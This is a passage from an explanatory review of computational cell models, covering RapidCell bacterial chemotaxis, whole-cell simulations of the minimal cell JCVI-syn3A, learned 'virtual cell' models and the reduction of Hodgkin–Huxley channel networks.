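Vladimirov, Løvdok and colleagues (2008), in *Dependence of Bacterial Chemotaxis on Gradient Shape and Adaptation Rate*, replaced nearly all of this with algebra. Their program, RapidCell, treats the receptors as clusters of 6 Tar and 12 Tsr, and all 18 receptors in a cluster are on or off together. This is the Monod–Wyman–Changeux (MWC) model, which biochemists first used for proteins with several subunits. The probability that a cluster is on is

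$$A=\frac{1}{1+e^{F}},\qquad F=\sum_{r}n_r\left[\varepsilon(m)+\ln\frac{1+S/K_r^{\text{off}}}{1+S/K_r^{\text{on}}}\right].$$

F is the free energy of the "on" state minus that of the "off" state, in units of thermal energy. S is the attractant concentration, and n_r is the number of receptors of type r in the cluster. The two K's are the dissociation constants for receptors that are off and on. For Tar binding aspartate, they are 1.7 micromolar when the receptor is off and 12 micromolar when it is on. Aspartate binds more tightly to receptors that are off, so adding it raises F and turns clusters off. Methylation lowers F and turns clusters on, because ε falls from 1 to −3 as the average number of methyl groups, m, rises from 0 to 8.

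The only differential equation in the signalling model is the one for methylation:

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=a\,(1-A)\,[\text{CheR}]-b\,A\,[\text{CheB}]$$

With RapidCell's constants, the net methylation rate is 0.01(1 − A) − 0.02A methyl groups per second, where A is receptor activity. The rate is zero only when A = 1/3, whatever the attractant concentration, so activity returns to this level unless the receptors run out of free methylation sites.

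CheY-P follows from setting its production equal to its removal. Micali, Colin and colleagues (2017), in *Drift and behavior of E. coli cells*, give a formula equivalent to

$$Y_p=\frac{Y_T}{1+\dfrac{\gamma_Y+k_Z Z}{k_Y A}},$$

where Y_T is the total amount of CheY, Z is the amount of CheZ, k_Y and k_Z are rate constants for adding and removing the phosphate, and γ_Y is the rate at which CheY-P loses its phosphate without CheZ. A steep measured curve then converts CheY-P into the fraction of time q that a motor turns counterclockwise:

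$$q=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1}{0.65}-1\right)\left(Y_p/Y_p^*\right)^{10.3}}$$

Here Y_p* is the adapted level, at which q is 65%. Each of the cell's five motors switches direction at random with the corresponding average times, and the cell tumbles when at least three are turning clockwise.

Suppose a cell adapted to water without aspartate swims into a concentration of 0.1 micromolar. The activity A falls from 0.33 to 0.27, whereas the activity of a single Tar receptor would fall only to 0.32. CheY-P drops by about 14%, and the share of time the motors spend turning counterclockwise rises from 65% to 89%. Methylation then closes about two-thirds of the remaining gap in activity every 17 seconds.

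### What the speed-up compares

Vladimirov and colleagues timed simulations of 1,000 seconds in the life of one cell. They ran RapidCell, AgentCell and the spatial StochSim on the same Pentium 4 computer. The time for BCT, an earlier simulator built from rate equations, comes from a run on a different computer that simulated a series of step changes in attractant instead of a swim.

| Program | How it represents the pathway | Time for 1,000 s | Computer |
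|---|---|---|---|
| StochSim, spatial version | individual molecules, with coupled receptors | several days | Pentium 4 |
| AgentCell | individual molecules, with independent receptors | 133 minutes | Pentium 4 |
| BCT | about 90 rate equations | 100 seconds | PowerPC G5 |
| RapidCell | one rate equation and formulas | 1 second | Pentium 4 |

RapidCell was thus about 8,000 times faster than AgentCell. On one processor, simulating 100,000 cells for 1,000 seconds each would take 28 hours with RapidCell and 25 years with AgentCell. Emonet and colleagues timed AgentCell at 83 minutes on another machine, which would make RapidCell closer to 5,000 times faster. If the BCT figure is roughly comparable, replacing molecules with rate equations made the simulation about 80 times faster, and replacing most of the rate equations with formulas made it a further 100 times faster.

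These programs differ in more than their level of detail, and the slower ones were less accurate in some respects. In simulations by Emonet and colleagues, 4 to 5 times as many cells reached a distant region with a gradient as without one, compared with about 15 times as many in experiments. A likely reason is that the model left out the coupling between receptors, which amplifies weak signals. Even the spatial StochSim responded too weakly compared with measurements by FRET, a fluorescence method that tracks kinase activity in living cells through the binding of CheY to CheZ. StochSim also adapted about eight times too fast.

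RapidCell matched the size and duration of the FRET responses but only roughly reproduced the recovery after attractant was removed. Its simulated cells also spread at a realistic rate without attractant, with a diffusion coefficient of 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ square centimetres per second against published values of 2.5 to 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. Matching the diffusion coefficient is an easy test, because a model with no receptors would also pass it given the right swimming speed, run length and tumble angles.

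Micali and colleagues made a harder prediction with a modified RapidCell. They simulated cells in gradients where the attractant concentration rises exponentially with distance, and found that the cells drift up the gradient fastest at two concentrations, one where Tar is most sensitive and one where Tsr is. When they tracked real bacteria in microfluidic channels, the Tar peak appeared at the predicted concentration. They did not test the Tsr peak, because such high concentrations harm the cells.

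The model can be reduced further, to a single formula for the drift speed. The formula agreed with the simulations in shallow gradients but not in steep ones, where the simulated drift never exceeded about 3.3 micrometres per second, less than a third of the swimming speed. In a steep gradient, the receptors shut off completely and the cell stops tumbling, so random rotation gradually turns it off course. The formula does not include this effect because it was derived for receptor activity that changes only slightly before the cell adapts.

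### Why so little chemistry was enough

Swimming decisions take about a second. Ligand binding, changes in receptor shape and the transfer of phosphate to CheY are faster, so RapidCell can use timescale separation to treat them as being at steady state. It also does not need to simulate how CheY-P binds to the motor, because the motor curve comes from direct measurements of the motor's response to CheY-P.

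The model has to track methylation over time, because if methylation also settled instantly, A would always be 1/3 and the cell could not detect a gradient. Vladimirov and colleagues saw this happen when they made adaptation more than 100 times faster than normal. They also found that the best adaptation rate was higher in steeper gradients, where faster adaptation was needed to keep CheY-P in the narrow range where the motor is sensitive.

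RapidCell's signalling has no randomness, though, and this changes the cell's behaviour even without attractant. A and CheY-P then stay constant, so the lengths of a motor's counterclockwise intervals follow an exponential distribution. Real motors have more long intervals than this distribution predicts. AgentCell reproduced this excess when Emonet and colleagues compared a simulated cell with a real one.

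Questions about position also need a larger model. *Adaptation Dynamics in Densely Clustered Chemoreceptors* uses the network-free simulator NFsim to place adaptation enzymes on a lattice of 7,200 receptor pairs, each with six neighbours. RapidCell tracks only an average methylation level, so it cannot show whether an enzyme modifies one patch of the array repeatedly. In *Developing Stochastic Models for Spatial Inference*, Yu, Choi and colleagues (2010) compared spatial simulations with data to infer where the proteins are in the cell.

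### Tests in single cells

Most of the data behind the cluster model were averages over hundreds or thousands of cells. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, measured single cells and found that their sensitivity changed with background concentration as the MWC formula predicts. RapidCell's constants match the measurements less well. At a background of 1 micromolar aspartate, the measured sensitivity implies that a 10% increase in aspartate lowers activity by about 0.2, while the equations above give 0.04. The measured adaptation time was 7.4 seconds, against about 28 seconds in RapidCell.

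Such differences may come partly from the strains and growth conditions, since the mixture of receptors changes as a culture grows. But Keegstra, Kamino and colleagues (2017), in *Phenotypic diversity and temporal variability in a bacterial signaling network*, found large differences even within one culture. Among cells without adaptation enzymes, both the concentration that halved the kinase's activity and the steepness of the response varied more than tenfold. A single set of constants therefore does not describe a population, though a modeller can give each simulated cell its own set.

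Kinase activity also fluctuates within a cell. Mattingly and colleagues' figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.08 in a typical cell, with fluctuations lasting around nine seconds. If the concentration changes by a factor of e over a centimetre, one run directly up the gradient changes activity by only about 0.003. In shallow gradients, the kinase carries at most about a hundredth of the information that the arriving aspartate molecules provide, mostly because of this internal noise. A noiseless model can still be used to find the concentration where average drift peaks, but it would poorly predict how well a cell can sense the gradient.

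The noise is much larger than expected from copy numbers alone. In one AgentCell run, the motor switched at a threshold of 1,422 CheY-P molecules, at which Poisson noise would be under 3%. *Multiple sources of slow activity fluctuations in a bacterial chemosensory network* traces the noise to random methylation, cooperation between receptors, and slow rearrangements within the receptor clusters.

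Keegstra, Avgidis and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous switching in a protein signalling array reveals near-critical cooperativity*, observed the effect of cooperation directly in mutants with one type of receptor and no adaptation enzymes. In 204 of 1,414 cells with only Tar, the kinase activity of the whole cell jumped between fully on and fully off, typically staying in each state for about 47 seconds. The jumps were reproduced by a lattice model in which each unit is on or off and each pair of neighbours in different states adds an energy J. The units flip independently when J is small, and the whole array flips together when J is large. The fitted J was within 3% of the critical value between these two regimes. The MWC model is the limit of infinite J, with the size of the group specified as a parameter.

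RapidCell's cluster of 18 is therefore better understood as an effective number than as a physical unit. How well its assumption that clusters settle instantly holds also depends on the cell. Mutants with only Tsr took 37 seconds to respond to a moderate dose of serine, and mutants with a well-mixed set of receptors took 2.2 seconds. Normal cells respond in about 0.1 seconds. Keegstra and colleagues attribute the faster response to disorder in the array, caused by mixed receptor types and uneven methylation.

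Natural arrays do seem to be disordered. In *Single-array measurements reveal non-uniform, mosaic-like chemosensory arrays in bacteria*, Frank, Livne and colleagues (2026) measured arrays one at a time and found that most had low cooperativity and that even arrays in the same cell responded differently. They think each array is a patchwork of cooperative regions with different receptor mixtures, fixed by how the array happened to assemble.

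Average responses may not be enough to identify the right mechanism. In the MWC model, ligand binding and kinase activity are in equilibrium, but in experiments activity responds more sharply than binding. Sherry and colleagues propose that kinases instead switch their neighbours on and off through reactions that consume energy. Their model fits the average responses about as well as the older models, and also produces the large fluctuations and the difference between binding and activity.

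Hathcock, Zheng and Tu (2026), in *A structure-based model of the bacterial chemosensory array*, found a similar ambiguity in a lattice model, where several sets of coupling strengths give the same average response but very different fluctuations. The model includes CheW, which RapidCell leaves out. Extra CheW forms rings that fill the holes in the array. In experiments with more of these rings, cells that could not adapt responded more steeply, and cells that could adapt became sensitive to lower concentrations. The model reproduces both effects. It also predicts that activity oscillates when the amount of CheW is close to its natural level, which single-cell recordings could test.

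## The minimal cell JCVI-syn3A: simulating a full cell cycle

The models of the galactose switch, growth factor signalling and chemotaxis each cover one pathway and assume that the rest of the cell supplies energy, ribosomes and raw materials. A whole-cell model has to include the processes that supply them, so modellers have started with the simplest cells available. One of these is the bacterium JCVI-syn3A (syn3A), from the J. Craig Venter Institute. *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell* describes how biologists there chemically synthesised the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, transplanted it into living *Mycoplasma* cells and then removed genes. Syn3A has 493 genes on one circular chromosome of 543,000 base pairs.

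A newborn cell is a sphere about 200 nanometres in radius, with a volume of 0.034 femtolitres, so a single molecule amounts to a concentration of 50 nanomolar. The cell holds about 77,000 proteins and 500 ribosomes but only about 200 mRNAs, so more than half of its 452 protein-coding genes have no mRNA at any given moment.

Biologists don't know what every gene does, even in this cell. *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* assigns 212 of the protein-coding genes to copying, reading and maintaining genetic information, 143 to metabolism and transport, and 6 to processes such as cell division. The other 91 have unclear functions. According to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, 30 genes of unclear function are essential, but no model can yet include what they do.

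### Earlier whole-cell models

In 2012, Jonathan Karr and colleagues published a model of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a natural bacterium with a small genome. *An introduction to whole-cell modeling* describes it as the first model to represent every characterised gene in a cell. The model had 28 modules, which used different kinds of mathematics and exchanged results as the simulation ran. For metabolism it used flux balance analysis, which looks for a set of reaction rates at which the cell makes and uses each metabolite equally fast. This method needs few rate constants, but it can't show how a metabolite builds up or runs out.

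Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, modelled syn3A's metabolism with rate equations instead, and treated its gene expression as a random process. The spatial version had 7,765 kinds of molecules and intermediates and more than 7,200 reactions. It simulated eight cells for only the first 20 minutes of the cell cycle, and the cells did not grow or copy their DNA.

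A well-mixed version of the model simulated the whole cycle in 207 cells, and 33 of them failed after running out of phosphoenolpyruvate, a product of sugar breakdown. Syn3A uses one molecule of it to import each glucose molecule and also uses it to make ATP, the molecule that powers many of the cell's reactions. A cell with none left can't import the glucose it needs to make more. Real cells may occasionally die this way, or some of the model's rate constants may be wrong. The published results describe the 174 healthy cells.

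### Four methods in one simulation

Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated the full cell cycle in three dimensions, including growth, chromosome replication and division. They divided the simulation among four methods, as Plenty of Room's *Have you ever wanted to simulate a whole cell* explains.

| Method | Main processes | What the program follows |
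|---|---|---|
| RDME | making proteins, breaking down RNA | molecules moving between small cubes |
| CME | copying genes into RNA, supplying amino acids to ribosomes | whole numbers of molecules |
| Rate equations | sugar breakdown, making nucleotides and lipids | concentrations |
| Brownian dynamics | movement and copying of the chromosome | the position of each piece of DNA |

The cubes are 10 nanometres wide, so a newborn cell contains about 34,000 of them, each holding more than two proteins on average. A ribosome is about 20 nanometres across, too big for one cube, so the program represents ribosomes differently from other molecules.

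For Brownian dynamics, the chromosome is a chain of 54,338 beads that each stand for 10 base pairs. Each bead moves according to

$$\gamma\,\frac{d\mathbf r}{dt}=-\nabla U+\mathbf R(t),$$

where γ is the drag from the surrounding fluid and R(t) is a random force that represents collisions with molecules too small to include. The energy U rises when the chain stretches or bends or when two beads overlap. The enzymes that pass one DNA strand through another also have to be represented, or the two copies of the chromosome would stay tangled. The program handles this by briefly making it easy for strands to cross.

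As in the yeast model, the parts run separately and exchange results at intervals. The rate equations give the supply of nucleotides, which determines how fast the cell copies its DNA. The number of enzymes made in the random part determines how fast metabolism runs. The chromosome part passes gene positions to the spatial grid, and new membrane changes the space in which everything moves. ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* describes exchanges every fraction of a second of cell time. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* (Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten, 2026) gives an interval of 4 seconds, so the chromosome apparently updates less often.

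### How the cell grows and divides

The simulated chemistry produces lipids and membrane proteins, and the program adds up the area they cover to get the area of the membrane. The cell's shape follows a rule based on microscope images. In the geometry that Maytin and colleagues describe, the cell remains a sphere until its volume has doubled, which takes about 65 minutes and brings the radius from 200 to 252 nanometres. By then its surface area has grown by a factor of only 2^(2/3), or 1.59. Two daughter cells the size of the original need twice the original area, so the cell keeps adding membrane for another 40 minutes at constant volume. During this time the program turns it into two overlapping spheres and moves them apart.

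Metabolism therefore determines when the cell divides, but the model includes no mechanism that pinches it in two. Only six genes are assigned to processes such as division, so there was little known chemistry to simulate. The rule also affects concentrations. If the number of ribosomes doubles at a steady rate over the cycle, their concentration falls by about a fifth in the first 65 minutes and recovers in the last 40. Looking for this dip in real cells would be a useful check on the geometry.

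### What went into the model and what came out

Thornburg and colleagues simulated 50 cells with slightly different starting conditions. The average doubling time was within two minutes of the measured 105 minutes, while the earlier well-mixed model gave 97. This is impressive for a model with thousands of reactions, but experiments repeatedly guided the simulations and helped refine them, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, so the result wasn't a blind prediction. Some of the imaging and DNA sequencing was done to inform the simulations.

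The time needed to copy the chromosome depended even more directly on an input. Two copying machines start at the same point and travel in opposite directions around the circle. Maytin and colleagues give a speed of 100 base pairs per second, based on measurements in a related *Mycoplasma*. At that speed, copying takes

$$\frac{543{,}000}{2\times100\ \text{s}^{-1}}\approx 2{,}700\ \text{s}=45\ \text{minutes}.$$

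The simulated cells took about 46 minutes to replicate their DNA. This shows that the nucleotide supply kept up, but the model's assumptions largely determined the duration.

DNA sequencing gives another check. In a population that is copying its DNA, the region where copying starts is present in more copies than the region where it ends. Maytin and colleagues report a simulated ratio of 1.28 and a measured ratio of about 1.2, but the agreement is looser than it first appears. Giving every minute of the cycle equal weight reproduces the simulated value. The start region exists once for 5 minutes and twice for 100, while the end region exists once for 50 minutes and twice for 55, so the ratio is 205/160 = 1.28. In a steadily growing culture, though, young cells outnumber old ones because each division produces two young cells. The standard formula for that case gives 2^(45/105) = 1.35, which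 is further from the measurement. The measured cells were in mid to late exponential growth, and some may already have stopped copying DNA, which would lower the measured ratio.

The mRNA half-lives are stronger evidence for the chemistry. In the 2022 model, each mRNA had to diffuse to one of 120 enzyme complexes that break down RNA, and longer molecules took longer to break down. The average half-life was close to the 2 minutes measured in *Mycoplasma gallisepticum*, and a few mRNAs had half-lives of up to 15 minutes, as some do in another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*. The 2026 model also reproduces measured half-lives.

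Protein numbers were less independent of the data. The 2022 model set each gene's transcription rate partly from the measured amount of its protein. If the 2026 model kept those settings, matching the amounts mainly shows that the calibration still works after growth and division are added. Ribosome numbers were intermediate in this respect. The starting number, 503 in the 2022 model, came from tomograms, but the simulated cell still has to assemble about as many again from separately made parts before it divides.

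ScienceBlog reports that about 55% of ribosomes and 70% of RNA polymerases, the enzymes that copy genes into RNA, were active at any moment in the new model. In the 2022 model, about 45% of ribosomes and 34% of polymerases were active. Thornburg and colleagues noted that 34% was within the range calculated for *E. coli*, 15.5% to 36.2%. The new model's 70% is about twice the top of that range. The two models may count active polymerases differently, and syn3A is not *E. coli*, but someone should measure the active fraction in syn3A directly.

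The simulation predicts how daughter cells will differ. Each molecule ended up in either daughter with nearly equal probability, so the number each daughter receives follows a binomial distribution. With 1,000 ribosomes, each daughter gets 500 on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. If a protein has only four copies, one daughter gets none in 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5% of divisions. Measurements on pairs of newly divided cells could test these numbers.

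### Missing parts

The model lets only one ribosome at a time translate an mRNA, whereas in real cells several often follow one another along the same molecule, forming a polysome. If a ribosome adds 10 amino acids a second, a protein of 1,000 amino acids takes 100 seconds to make. An mRNA with a half-life of 2 minutes lasts 173 seconds on average, so in the model it would yield fewer than two copies on average. With ribosomes 120 nucleotides apart, up to 25 could work on that mRNA at once. The one-ribosome limit explains why the model makes too little of some proteins, especially large ones. Maytin and colleagues cite an estimate that 20–40% of syn3A's ribosomes could be in polysomes, based on how close together they are in tomograms. The estimate is uncertain because the tomograms did not show which way the ribosomes were facing.

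Gaps in knowledge about the cell are harder to fill than gaps in the model's list of reactions. The 2022 model includes metabolic reactions with no known gene, on the assumption that uncharacterised proteins carry them out. Most of its starting metabolite concentrations were scaled from *E. coli* values, because only relative measurements existed for syn3A. Most rate constants came from related organisms. These values may be accurate enough to predict the doubling time, which depends on many reactions together, but still be wrong for individual enzymes.

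### Separating the two chromosomes

The 2026 simulation also needed an artificial force of about 12 piconewtons to push the two copies of the chromosome apart. Bacteria often have dedicated proteins for this, but syn3A lacks the best-known ones. It does have SMC complexes, ring-shaped protein machines that attach to DNA and pull it into growing loops. Maytin and colleagues tested whether these could do the job without the force. They found that the outcome depended mostly on the loop coverage,

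$$\frac{N v \tau}{L},$$

where N is the number of active complexes per chromosome, v is the speed at which each extends its loop, τ is the time it stays attached and L is the length of the chromosome. The whole-cell simulation had 50 complexes working at 500 base pairs per second, but each stayed attached for only 4 seconds, so the coverage was 50 × 500 × 4/543,000 = 0.18. In 27 simulations with other values, the chromosomes generally separated when the coverage was above about 1. There were two exceptions, one at 0.92 that separated and one at 1.29 that did not.

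Existing measurements don't establish whether real cells reach that level. Maytin and colleagues estimate that syn3A has 12 to 50 active complexes. Related proteins in other organisms move at 100 to 1,000 base pairs per second, and one in *E. coli* stays attached for about 65 seconds. Together, these values give a coverage ranging from 0.14 at the lowest estimates to 6 at the highest. In simulations where the loops grew only as fast as syn3A copies its DNA, the chromosomes did not separate in time, even with 50 complexes that stayed attached for 200 seconds.

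The simulations did less well in a second comparison, with measurements of which parts of the chromosome touch each other. In syn3A, these contacts are spread almost evenly over long distances. The simulations reproduced this only when SMC complexes stayed attached to the DNA for about 2,500 seconds, far longer than measured in any living bacterium that Maytin and colleagues cite. They suggest that real complexes sometimes bind a stretch of DNA that is far away along the chromosome but close in space, which the model does not include.

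Computing power also limits the chromosome model. For most of the cycle, the program runs 20,000 steps of 25 nanoseconds for every 2 seconds of cell time. The DNA therefore gets only half a millisecond of random motion to recover from each round of looping, which is 4,000 times too little. This would leave the DNA too compact, so Maytin and colleagues temporarily triple its thickness to push the strands apart. Even so, the simulated ribosomes collect near the edge of the cell, whereas tomograms show them spread throughout.

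*Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A's expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* argues that earlier chromosome models left out two likely causes of the real arrangement: electrical forces and the thousands of proteins between the strands. Those models also placed ribosomes according to the tomograms and then threaded DNA through the remaining space. This method made the DNA fill the cell from the start, so its spread was not evidence that the models' physics was right.

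The follow-up by Maytin and colleagues replaced metabolism and gene expression with simple growth curves. It shows that the artificial force may be unnecessary, but a full simulation without the force would also have to keep the genes accessible and the metabolism running while the loops form.

### What a cell cycle costs

Each simulated cell took four to six days on two graphics processors, and the 50 cells took 15,000 processor-hours in total, according to the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026). The simulation ran about 55 to 80 times slower than the living cell. Simulating chromosome copying had nearly doubled the running time until Maytin ran it on a separate processor.

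Simulating every reaction randomly would take far longer. An often-quoted estimate for a bacterial cell cycle is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ reaction events. An SSA program that handled 10 million events per second would need between four months and 32 years to simulate one cell. Most of these events would be molecules binding and letting go again, and very few would produce net chemical change. Thornburg and colleagues calculated in 2022 that syn3A takes up 15,000 glucose molecules per second and makes at most 45,000 ATP from them, or about 280 million ATP in 105 minutes.

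Tracking the positions of small molecules would take even more computation, as with galactose in yeast. The molecules of a single metabolite at 1 millimolar, diffusing at 100 square micrometres per second, would make nearly 10¹⁵ jumps between cubes over a cell cycle. Using rate equations for metabolism avoids simulating these jumps.

### Models with nearly every atom

Other researchers are modeling the structure of syn3A in near-atomic detail. Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, assembled a model of the whole cell for a type of molecular dynamics called Martini, which represents small groups of atoms as single beads. *Recent Progress in Modeling and Simulation of Biomolecular Crowding and Condensation* describes a similar structural model of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which its makers converted back into one that represents individual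 atoms.

These models show how molecules might fit together in a crowded cell, but they can't simulate a cell cycle. At 10¹¹ atoms per femtolitre, syn3A has more than 3 billion atoms. Grouping about ten atoms into each bead, counting hydrogen, would give about 300 million beads. With a typical Martini time step of 20 femtoseconds, a cell cycle would take 3 × 10¹⁷ steps, or about 10²⁶ bead movements. The beads also can't change from one chemical type to another, so the simulated cell would not digest sugar or make proteins, however long the program ran.

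Even setting up such a model is so demanding that researchers use scaled-down versions of the cell. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* presents one with half the real diameter and an eighth of the volume. It contains 7,193 proteins, 554 RNAs and 34,693 metabolites, and includes only molecules that have Martini descriptions. *The matter/life nexus in biological cells* (2024) describes a compromise that leaves out the water molecules and moves the larger molecules by Brownian dynamics. This model is intended to simulate cell functions over minutes, but it was still at an early stage.

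The near-atomic models could still provide parameters for the kinetic ones. For example, a short simulation of a crowded region could estimate how fast a protein diffuses there, and an RDME simulation of the whole cell cycle could then use that estimate.

### From a bacterium to the cell body of a neuron

A neuron's cell body with a diameter of 20 micrometres has a volume of about 4,200 femtolitres, or 125,000 times that of a newborn syn3A cell. The simplest estimate multiplies the computing time by this factor. The table shows this estimate for three spatial simulations, including the yeast model of Wu and colleagues. Computing time is the number of seconds one graphics processor runs for each second of cell time.

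| Simulation | Cell volume (femtolitres) | Cost | Cost scaled to a neuron's cell body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn3A, 2022, no growth | 0.034 | 24–30 | 3–4 million |
| Syn3A, 2026, full cycle | 0.034 | 110–165 | 14–21 million |
| Yeast galactose network | 35.7 | 25 | 3,000 |

At the 2026 rate, the 15,000 graphics-processor hours used to simulate 50 cell cycles would cover about three seconds of activity in one neuron's cell body. Simulating that cell body in real time would take 14 to 21 million graphics processors.

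The amount of computation depends heavily on what the model includes, as the yeast row shows. Yeast has a thousand times the volume of syn3A, but Wu and colleagues' simulation took less computation because it had far fewer species and wider cubes. Scaling up from their simulation instead of from syn3A gives an estimate several thousand times lower. A large computer might therefore be able to simulate one pathway in a neuron's cell body, but it could not simulate all the cell body's chemistry at syn3A's level of detail.

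The scaling assumes the same cube size, density of molecules and mixture of methods. It also assumes that the work divides perfectly among processors, although Wu and colleagues got at most a 2.5-fold speedup from four. Half of the processors in the 2026 study handled only the chromosome, and the estimate scales their work by 125,000 even though human DNA is only about 12,000 times longer than syn3A's. Correcting for this would cut the estimate nearly in half. Other differences would raise it. A human cell has around 20,000 protein-coding genes, and many of its proteins have several phosphorylation sites. Electrical signals also change ion concentrations within milliseconds, so the parts of a hybrid simulation would have to exchange data more often. The estimate also leaves out the branches that carry signals to and from the cell body.

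Faster computers would shorten the simulations but would not help identify the unknown reactions. Modeling Syn3A took years of dedicated experiments, even though the cell has fewer than 500 genes, and the function of about a fifth of its protein-coding genes is still unclear.

### Virtual cells learned from data

One way to avoid specifying the reactions is to learn a cell's behaviour from measurements. Most of these "virtual cells" are neural networks trained on single-cell RNA sequencing, which counts the RNA from each gene in thousands or millions of individual cells. A typical task is to predict how those counts change when a drug is added or a gene is switched off. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual cells*, describe the general scheme in three steps, which without the extra inputs for other types of data are

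$$z_t=E(X_t),\qquad z_{t+\Delta t}=T(z_t,P,\Delta t),\qquad \hat Y_{t+\Delta t}=D(z_{t+\Delta t}).$$

The encoder E compresses the measurements X into a list of numbers z. The transition T changes those numbers in response to a perturbation P, such as a drug, and the decoder D turns the result into predicted measurements Y. A kinetic model also has a state that changes over time, but its transitions are reactions and its state consists of concentrations and copy numbers, which the numbers in z usually don't represent.

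Learned models have an advantage for human cells, where most rate constants are unknown and RNA data are plentiful, but they have had trouble beating very simple predictions. In a 2025 study in *Nature Methods*, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested how well five large pretrained models and two other neural networks predicted the effects of changing the activity of one or two genes. None did better than the simple baselines. For two genes, one baseline added the separate effects. If changing the first gene raises the logarithm of an RNA's level by 1 and changing the second lowers it by 0.4, the baseline predicts a rise of 0.6 when both are changed. This baseline leaves out interactions between the genes, although interactions are the main reason to want a model of the cell.

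New models have appeared quickly since then, several of them trained on much larger collections of experiments. In an October 2026 review, Ma and colleagues conclude that larger or more complex models still don't consistently predict unfamiliar perturbations better in independent tests. Some models may do well on particular tasks, especially when the new cells resemble those in the training data. A drug company choosing which of 10,000 compounds to test first could benefit from a modestly accurate model without needing to know the mechanism.

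Replacing a kinetic model would require different data. RNA sequencing normally destroys the cell, so it gives separate snapshots of different cells instead of the history of one. It also misses most of what proteins do after the cell has made them. Some newer models include protein measurements, and a few learn equations for change over time, but they still depend on how often someone measured the cells. An *E. coli* cell controls whether it tumbles by adding phosphate to proteins it already has, and it responds within about a second. Its RNA hardly changes in that time, so a model trained on RNA alone cannot learn how this control works.

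## The nerve impulse: from channel molecules to two-variable neuron models

An *E. coli* cell takes about a second to change how it swims, but a nerve impulse lasts only a few milliseconds. The chemistry that produces it is also simpler. Proteins called ion channels change shape and let charged atoms (ions) through the cell membrane. At rest, the inside of a neuron is about 65 millivolts (mV) more negative than the outside. If an input raises the voltage enough, sodium channels open and sodium ions flow in, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels. The sodium channels then inactivate, which stops the inflow, while slower potassium channels open and let potassium ions out, bringing the voltage back down. The impulse, or spike, travels along the axon, the fibre that carries the neuron's signals to other cells.

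Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the nerve impulse with four equations in 1952, using measurements on the squid's giant axon. Nobody had yet observed an individual channel, but their equations are also the rate equations of a network of channel molecules, provided that there are many channels and the parts of each channel move independently.

### How eight states become one product

In the standard molecular version of the model, a sodium channel has three identical m gates, which open when the voltage rises, and one h gate, which closes to inactivate the channel. The channel conducts only when all four gates are open. Between zero and three m gates can be open, with the h gate open or closed, so the channel has 4 × 2 = 8 states, connected by 20 reactions. A potassium channel has four identical n gates, so it has five states and eight reactions.

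The rates of these reactions depend on the voltage, and the voltage depends on how many channels are open. The propensities therefore change between events, whereas the ordinary SSA holds them constant. Pu and Thomas (2020), in *Fast and Accurate Langevin Simulations of Stochastic Hodgkin-Huxley Dynamics*, note that many modellers ignore this change, and that doing so barely affects means and variances if there are at least about 40 channels of each type.

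The rate equations for this network have 14 variables: the voltage, eight sodium states and five potassium states. Hodgkin and Huxley needed only four:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt}=I-g_{Na}\,m^3h\,(V-E_{Na})-g_K\,n^4\,(V-E_K)-g_L(V-E_L)$$

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\alpha_x(V)\,(1-x)-\beta_x(V)\,x\qquad\text{for }x=m,\,h,\,n$$

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the input current. Each g is the conductance with all channels of that type open, each E is the voltage at which the current through those channels reverses direction, and L stands for a constant leak. The variables m, h and n are the fractions of gates that are open.

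If the gates are independent, the fraction of potassium channels with all four open is n⁴, and the fraction with exactly three open is 4n³(1 − n). A channel with three open gates gains the fourth at rate α_n, and a fully open channel can lose any of its four at rate β_n each. The rate equation for the open state is therefore

$$\frac{d(n^4)}{dt}=\alpha_n\cdot4n^3(1-n)-4\beta_n\,n^4=4n^3\,\frac{dn}{dt},$$

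which is exactly what the equation for n implies. The same argument gives m³h for sodium. Pu and Thomas prove that every solution of the four equations is also a solution of the 14, even while the voltage changes. In their simulations, channels that started in some other mixture of states quickly settled into this one. The reduction needs no gap between fast and slow reactions. It is exact for the same reason as Feret and colleagues' fragments: the sites do not affect one another.

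Real gates are not fully independent. According to *Fluctuations When Driving Between Nonequilibrium Steady States* (2016), the inactivation gate cannot plug a sodium channel until at least some of the activation gates have opened. *The What and Where of Adding Channel Noise to the Hodgkin-Huxley Equations* (Goldwyn and Shea-Brown, 2011) discusses a later model of the squid channels that describes the axon's spiking more accurately. The sodium channel in that model cannot be split into identical, independent gates, so a modeller has to keep its separate states.

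### The noise in the number of open channels

The four equations give only the average number of open channels. If there are N independent channels, each open with probability p, the number open follows a binomial distribution. White, Rubinstein and Kay, in *Channel noise in neurons*, give the ratio of its standard deviation to its mean:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}$$

If each channel is open with probability p = 0.1, a membrane with 100 channels has 10 ± 3 open, a relative spread of 30%. A membrane with 10,000 channels has 1,000 ± 30 open, a relative spread of 3%.

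Between spikes, p is so far below 0.1 that even thousands of channels don't average out the noise. At the squid axon's resting voltage, the standard constants give p = m³h ≈ 0.00009. A patch with 6,000 sodium channels then has half a channel open on average, with a relative spread of about 140%. Goldwyn and Shea-Brown simulated a patch with 6,000 sodium and 1,800 potassium channels, and it fired without any input, whereas under the Hodgkin–Huxley equations the same patch would stay at rest.

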